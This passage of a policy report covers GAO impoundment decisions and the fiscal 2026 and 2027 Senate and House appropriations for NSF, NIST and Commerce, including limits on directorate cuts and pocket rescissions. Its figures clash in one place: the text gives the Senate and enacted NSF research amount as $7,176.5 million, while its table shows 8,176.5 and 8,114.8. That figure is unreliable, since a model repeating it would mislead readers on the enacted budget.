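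A new administration can also delay research awards to check them against its priorities. In 2018 GAO accepted such a review at the Energy Department's advanced research agency, where officials cleared awards on a rolling basis and released nearly all the money. NIH's case differed because the agency had cancelled existing grants and its spending stayed low after the stated pause ended.

GAO's October 2026 decision *Department of Health and Human Services—Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality* bears more directly on NSF's lump-sum research account. HHS had announced layoffs of the staff who administered the health research agency's grants, and the agency then made fewer awards. GAO agreed that an agency has wide discretion over how to divide a lump sum, but held that it must still commit the money to some permissible purpose. GAO found that HHS had violated the Act by withholding the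 agency's funds. It issued the decision more than a year after the fiscal year in question ended.

### What the decisions mean for NSF, NIST and Commerce

GAO does not appear to have issued an impoundment decision on NSF or any part of the Commerce Department, including NIST, since the start of 2025. None of the ten recent decisions listed in GAO's guide concerns them, and neither do the decisions GAO published on October 7, 2026, which cover health research, Education Department grants and Environmental Protection Agency grants.

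GAO's reasoning about NIH applies in part to NSF. NSF's nine-day halt in June 2026 and its instruction to pull back queued awards resemble the official acts that GAO relied on at NIH. If NSF gave GAO no explanation for these actions, the burden of proof would count against NSF, as it did against HHS.

NSF has two defenses that NIH lacked. Its 2026 research money lasts until September 2027, while most NIH appropriations last one year. NSF also appears to plan to spend much of the money on the X-Labs initiative, whereas GAO saw no sign that NIH planned another use for its money. The October 2026 decision suggests that GAO would accept the shift to X-Labs if the research account covers it. GAO would be less likely to accept a long delay in which NSF neither funded the old programs nor took reasonable steps to start the new one. Cuts to the staff who make awards would not automatically excuse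 NSF.

NIST's short releases in early 2026 look more like Interior's pause, because they lasted weeks, OMB then released the full year's funding, and the money does not expire. Commerce's semiconductor funds are harder to classify because the department cancelled existing awards, as NIH did. To defend the delay as programmatic, Commerce would need to show real progress toward new awards.

In a December 2020 decision on the Commerce Department's 2018 and 2019 appropriations, GAO considered whether a delay in filling vacant positions counts as an impoundment. The question is relevant again at NSF, where a staff shortage could keep grant money from going out even after OMB has released it.

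### Why the findings have not forced the money out

A GAO finding does not by itself release withheld funds, and White House officials say they do not feel bound by a congressional agency. After GAO rejected the 2026 pocket rescission, Vought called it "hyper partisan" and said its legal conclusions depended on "whether Democrats are in the White House," Roll Call reported. GAO's record does not fit that charge well. Of the ten recent decisions in its guide, four found a violation, four found none and two were mixed. GAO also cleared Interior's pause under Trump by the same reasoning it had applied in 2021 to Joe Biden's pause in border wall construction.

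GAO can sue to release withheld money but has not done so under the current administration. It must wait 25 days before suing, which makes a suit difficult late in the fiscal year. GAO sent Congress its review of the 2025 pocket rescission on September 12, 18 days before the money expired, and its 2026 review on September 29, with one day left. Neither date left enough time for the wait. A suit over NSF's 2026 research money would be more practical because GAO could begin the process months before September 2027.

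Missing information also slows GAO down. It normally checks apportionments when it looks for an improper hold, but OMB had taken them offline during the 2025 reviews, and neither HHS nor Interior supplied them. When GAO reviewed the 2025 foreign aid request, it asked the State Department and the US Agency for International Development whether they were withholding the money, but neither answered before GAO finished.

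If the Supreme Court's preliminary view of the Impoundment Control Act holds, universities and other grant recipients cannot sue under the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce an appropriation that the president has proposed to rescind. That would leave much of the enforcement to GAO, which has not sued. In August 2025 the Court also ruled 5–4, in a preliminary order on NIH's terminated grants, that claims for the grant money probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract cases against the government. A researcher whose NSF proposal never became a signed grant would have trouble bringing a contract claim there.

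GAO's leadership adds to the uncertainty. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025, leaving GAO with the acting head whose caution Collins has described. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates for the permanent post, but the president chooses the nominee and the Senate votes on the choice. Trump can therefore nominate the official who would decide whether to sue his administration, and that official's term would last well beyond Trump's presidency.

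## How Senate appropriators tried to protect enacted science and AI money

GAO has not sued, and the Supreme Court doubts that grant recipients can. The appropriators were left with the text of their own bills and whatever pressure they could apply. In fiscal 2026 they got most of the money they wanted for NSF but had much less control over how the agency used it.

### The fiscal 2026 bill

NSF's final budget was much closer to the Senate's figure than to the House's or the administration's. The amounts below are in millions of dollars and come from the Congressional Research Service and the *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science groups.

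| | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF total | 3,903.2 | 7,000.0 | 9,000.0 | 8,750.0 |
| Research and education | 3,276.2 | 6,373.0 | 8,176.5 | 8,114.8 |
| Construction | 251.0 | 251.0 | 350.0 | 251.0 |
| Operations and award management | 355.0 | 355.0 | 444.0 | 355.0 |

Congress adopted the Senate's figure of $7,176.5 million for NSF research. For operations, it adopted the administration's figure, which was $89 million below the Senate's. This protected the research money but cut NSF's capacity to distribute it. The Senate Appropriations Committee predicted in a summary that the funding would support nearly 10,000 new competitive awards. By mid-September, NSF had made 6,200 grants.

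The House bill provided about $1.28 billion for NIST, according to Axios (2025), and the Senate bill about $1.60 billion. The enacted total was $1.847 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The increase over the Senate's figure went to local projects. The Senate bill provided $1.197 billion for NIST's own programs, and the final law provided about $1.184 billion.

The AI amounts are small and appear mostly in the explanatory statement. It provides at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Federal Budget IQ. The $10 million is a ceiling, so NIST could spend much less on the center without departing from the statement. At NSF, the agreement includes $30 million for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power. Congress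 set no total for AI across NSF, although the administration had requested one.

A dispute over the FBI's headquarters held up the Senate bill for a week. On July 1, 2025, the Justice Department notified the committees that it was redirecting money Congress had provided for a new FBI building in the Washington region. The administration wanted to use an existing building in the capital instead of the planned site in Maryland, Van Hollen's state. When the committee considered the bill on July 10, Van Hollen won an amendment to block the move, with help from Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. Other Republicans then turned against the whole bill, and Collins suspended the meeting. The committee approved the bill without the amendment on July 17 by a vote of 19–10, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*.

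Like the FBI dispute, the science disputes raised the question of how far an agency can redirect enacted money by notifying the committees. In the final law, Congress (2026) froze the rest of the redirected FBI money until the bureau submits a completed architectural and engineering plan. The Senate passed the package 82–15 in January 2026.

### Limits in the statute

The appropriators were most successful at protecting amounts they wrote into the law itself. The administration requested nothing for NIST's network of manufacturing advice centers in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). Moran's bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2025), directed that "$175,000,000 shall be for the Hollings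 Manufacturing Extension Partnership." Congress enacted that amount, and OMB scheduled all of it for release in installments by July 2026. The administration still proposed cutting the account that funds the centers by the same $175 million for 2027, according to APS News (2026).

Congress also kept Trump from refusing NSF's 2026 construction money the way he had in 2025 by providing it as ordinary funding, which did not depend on his agreement.

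Section 542 of the 2026 Act protects indirect costs, the share of a grant that pays for a university's buildings and administration. Universities negotiate their rates with the government. Congress ordered NSF, NASA and the Commerce Department to "continue to apply the negotiated indirect cost rates" as they had in 2024, and barred them from using appropriated money to develop or carry out changes. OMB's proposed rule on federal financial assistance may be a harder test of this protection. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, argues that locking in the 2024 rates would make it difficult for OMB to impose lower ones. Locking in the rates would not block the rest of the rule.

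Congress could have controlled NSF's research money more tightly. In the same part of the Act, it required NASA to spend at least the amount listed for each purpose in a table for its $7.25 billion science account. The paragraph on NSF research has no such requirement.

### The 5 percent limit on directorate cuts

The appropriators used the explanatory statement to tell NSF to distribute its research money equitably, adding that "No directorate shall receive more than a 5 percent reduction" from its fiscal 2024 level. COSSA welcomed this as a message that Congress wanted NSF to keep supporting every area of science.

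The limit is in the explanatory statement, not the statute. The statute's paragraph funding NSF research sets the total, the expiration date and some amounts for polar work, but it does not mention directorates. Section 4 of the Act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the explanatory statement the same effect as a joint statement from a conference committee, the House and Senate negotiators who settle a final bill. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), however, the Supreme Court held that an agency has no legal duty to follow such directions when the statute provides a lump sum, although it may face political consequences for ignoring them.

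NSF did not follow Congress's 5 percent limit on cuts to each directorate. Cutting all six traditional research directorates by 5 percent would have taken about $270 million. By Widder's count they lost $860 million, or 16 percent, which was roughly $590 million more than Congress had told NSF to allow. The social sciences directorate had $290.3 million in 2024 and should have kept at least $276 million under the limit, but NSF cut it by 40 percent, to about $174 million.

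Funding for the computing directorate, which supports much of NSF's AI research, also fell below the limit. The directorate's 2024 budget was $989.4 million, so it lost at least $49 million. NSF's total AI spending may not have fallen, because the technology directorate also funds AI and its budget grew.

NSF could object that Congress did not enact separate amounts for the directorates in 2024, so the baseline has to come from NSF's own spending plan. But the plan's total for research was only $17.7 million above the enacted amount, far too little to explain the cuts. A stronger objection is that the final agreement also kept directions from the earlier House report unless it stated otherwise. The House had told NSF to prioritize AI and quantum computing and encouraged it to use the technology directorate to work with companies. NSF can fairly say that Congress asked it to favor some fields,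 but the 5 percent limit set how far the others could fall.

NSF therefore disregarded a clear instruction but probably didn't break the appropriations statute. Violating section 505 would be more serious, because its notice requirement is law and also covers reorganizations and new programs. If NSF made the cuts without notifying the committees in advance, it violated the Act.

### Reports and notices

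Section 507 of the 2026 Act requires NSF to give the committees "a quarterly report on the status of balances" within 30 days of the end of each quarter. NSF must separate the money by the year Congress appropriated it and show how much it has committed internally but not yet obligated. The report for the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, was due on October 30. A complete report would have shown how much of the $1.7 billion that OMB expected NSF to carry over had been carried over, but not which directorates had lost money, because the law requires these figures only for whole accounts.

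The spending plan due to Congress in March was supposed to fill that gap. But NSF submitted a plan to OMB in June, just before managers learned of large cuts, so its budget was evidently not settled in March. A plan delivered on time would have been of limited use to the committees if NSF redrew it three months later.

For 2027, the Senate appropriators propose more reporting as a remedy. Their drafts add or strengthen requirements on spending plans and indirect cost rates, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. More frequent reports could help the committees notice a delay while the money is still available, but they would not force an agency to award a grant.

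### Letters and public pressure

Letters have had little visible effect on the largest sums. Collins and Murray's protest in March 2025 did not recover NSF's $234 million for construction.

Pressure worked better for an ocean research network, which was given a reprieve in June 2026. A research facility is in some ways easier to defend than a grant program because it has identifiable users and its closure is hard to hide. The 2026 Act also requires NSF to notify the appropriations committees at least 30 days before it decommissions or otherwise disposes of a facility worth more than $2.5 million, which gives supporters time to object. Researchers with pending proposals may not know they have anything to object to, especially when managers tell staff not to inform them.

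### The fiscal 2027 bills

The administration requested about $3.96 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, 55 percent less than Congress had provided for 2026. The House committee approved $7 billion on May 13 by a vote of 32–28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). Committee chair Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, said the bill "right-sizes government," as Scientific American reported. Grace Meng, the CJS subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued for "doubling down on the investments in science."

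The Senate committee published its version on November 12 in a group of five bills released after a long delay, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) is marked as a draft "in preparation for markup." So the committee had not voted on it, whereas it had approved the 2026 bill before House and Senate negotiators settled the final version.

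| | House bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|
| NSF total | $7.0 billion | $8.83 billion |
| NIST total | About $1.0 billion, without local projects | $1.1 billion |
| NSF social sciences directorate | No position on its elimination | Rejects its elimination |
| Indirect cost rates | Keeps the 2024 rates | Keeps the 2024 rates |
| National Science Board budget | Up $50,000 | Flat at $5 million |

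COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) notes that the House bill does not mention the social sciences, which leaves NSF free to dissolve the directorate that funds them. The two chambers are closer on indirect costs. The House kept section 542, so its protection for those costs has a good chance of surviving in a final bill. AAU, an association of research universities, welcomed the House's decision.

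In April 2026, the administration dismissed every member of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF. The House bill would still give the board a small increase of $50,000, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) from FABBS, which represents behavioral and brain science societies. Senate appropriators express alarm at the dismissals in their draft, but neither that statement nor the House increase restores any members to the board.

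The House would provide $725 million for NIST's laboratory programs, excluding local projects, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). This is $119 million below the 2026 level and $4 million below the administration's request. The cut could affect NIST's AI work, which this account funds. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists AI among the fields that the $1.1 billion for NIST should support but does not set an amount for it.

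The Senate draft also tries to speed up grants, but the protection it describes for the Justice Department is stronger than the one for NSF. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a provision in the bill itself to have the Justice Department distribute grants in a "timely, orderly, and predictable manner." The accompanying directions for NSF cover the timely release of funding opportunities, the announcements that invite researchers to apply. Those directions would address only part of the 2026 slowdown, because NSF could publish every announcement on schedule and still leave finished award recommendations waiting.

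Senate appropriators criticize the administration in the directions accompanying their draft for not complying with the earlier limits on directorate cuts. NSF has already shown it is willing to disregard such directions. A statutory minimum for each directorate would be harder to avoid, but it would also reduce NSF's freedom to move money toward better proposals during the year, which is a real drawback for a research agency.

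A continuing resolution was funding the agencies until December 11, 2026. As of early December, Congress had not agreed on NSF's 2027 budget or on the protections. The previous year's final numbers were closer to the Senate's than to the House's, which favors the Senate this time too. The administration's request for air traffic control money may also give the appropriators some room to bargain. Vought and the transportation secretary requested $30.1 billion on November 12, and five days later the request had grown to $50.1 billion.

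Congress could also run out of time and pass another continuing resolution, as it did in March 2025, when it funded NSF for the rest of the fiscal year at the 2024 level and under the 2024 conditions. A similar measure now would probably preserve the 2026 rules on indirect costs and reporting, but Congress would have to add any new protections separately.

### The disagreement over pocket rescissions

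After Trump proposed canceling $810 million in September 2026, Collins said lawmakers were "already looking at language" against pocket rescissions for the 2027 funding deal, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators seek ways to curb Trump’s spending cancellations* (2026). Murray doubted that Republicans would follow through, saying Democrats had tried to put such language in earlier bills "and the Republicans blocked it."

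Murkowski was open to using the annual bills but wanted Congress to look more broadly at the 1974 Impoundment Control Act. She also warned against relying on the courts, saying "Congress needs to save ourselves." Mike Rounds of South Dakota, another Republican appropriator, compared pocket rescissions to a line-item veto but expected the courts would eventually have to step in. Kennedy was glad that Vought was making the cuts, since Congress was not making them.

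The two leaders of the CJS subcommittee have worked mainly through its spending bill. Moran reported the 2026 version, whose research total for NSF became law, and his name is on the 2027 draft. Van Hollen forced the committee to vote on redirected money in the FBI dispute, which caused a week's delay. The votes that July also exposed a weakness in Collins's plan. Other Republicans can threaten to abandon the whole bill over a limit on the administration, even when a majority of the committee supports that limit.

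Collins's approach has a practical advantage over Murkowski's. Trump may accept a limit he dislikes if it comes in a bill that funds programs he wants, while he could veto a separate change to the 1974 Act without losing that funding. But a limit in an annual bill may cover only that year's money, in which case the appropriators would have to get it passed again the next year.
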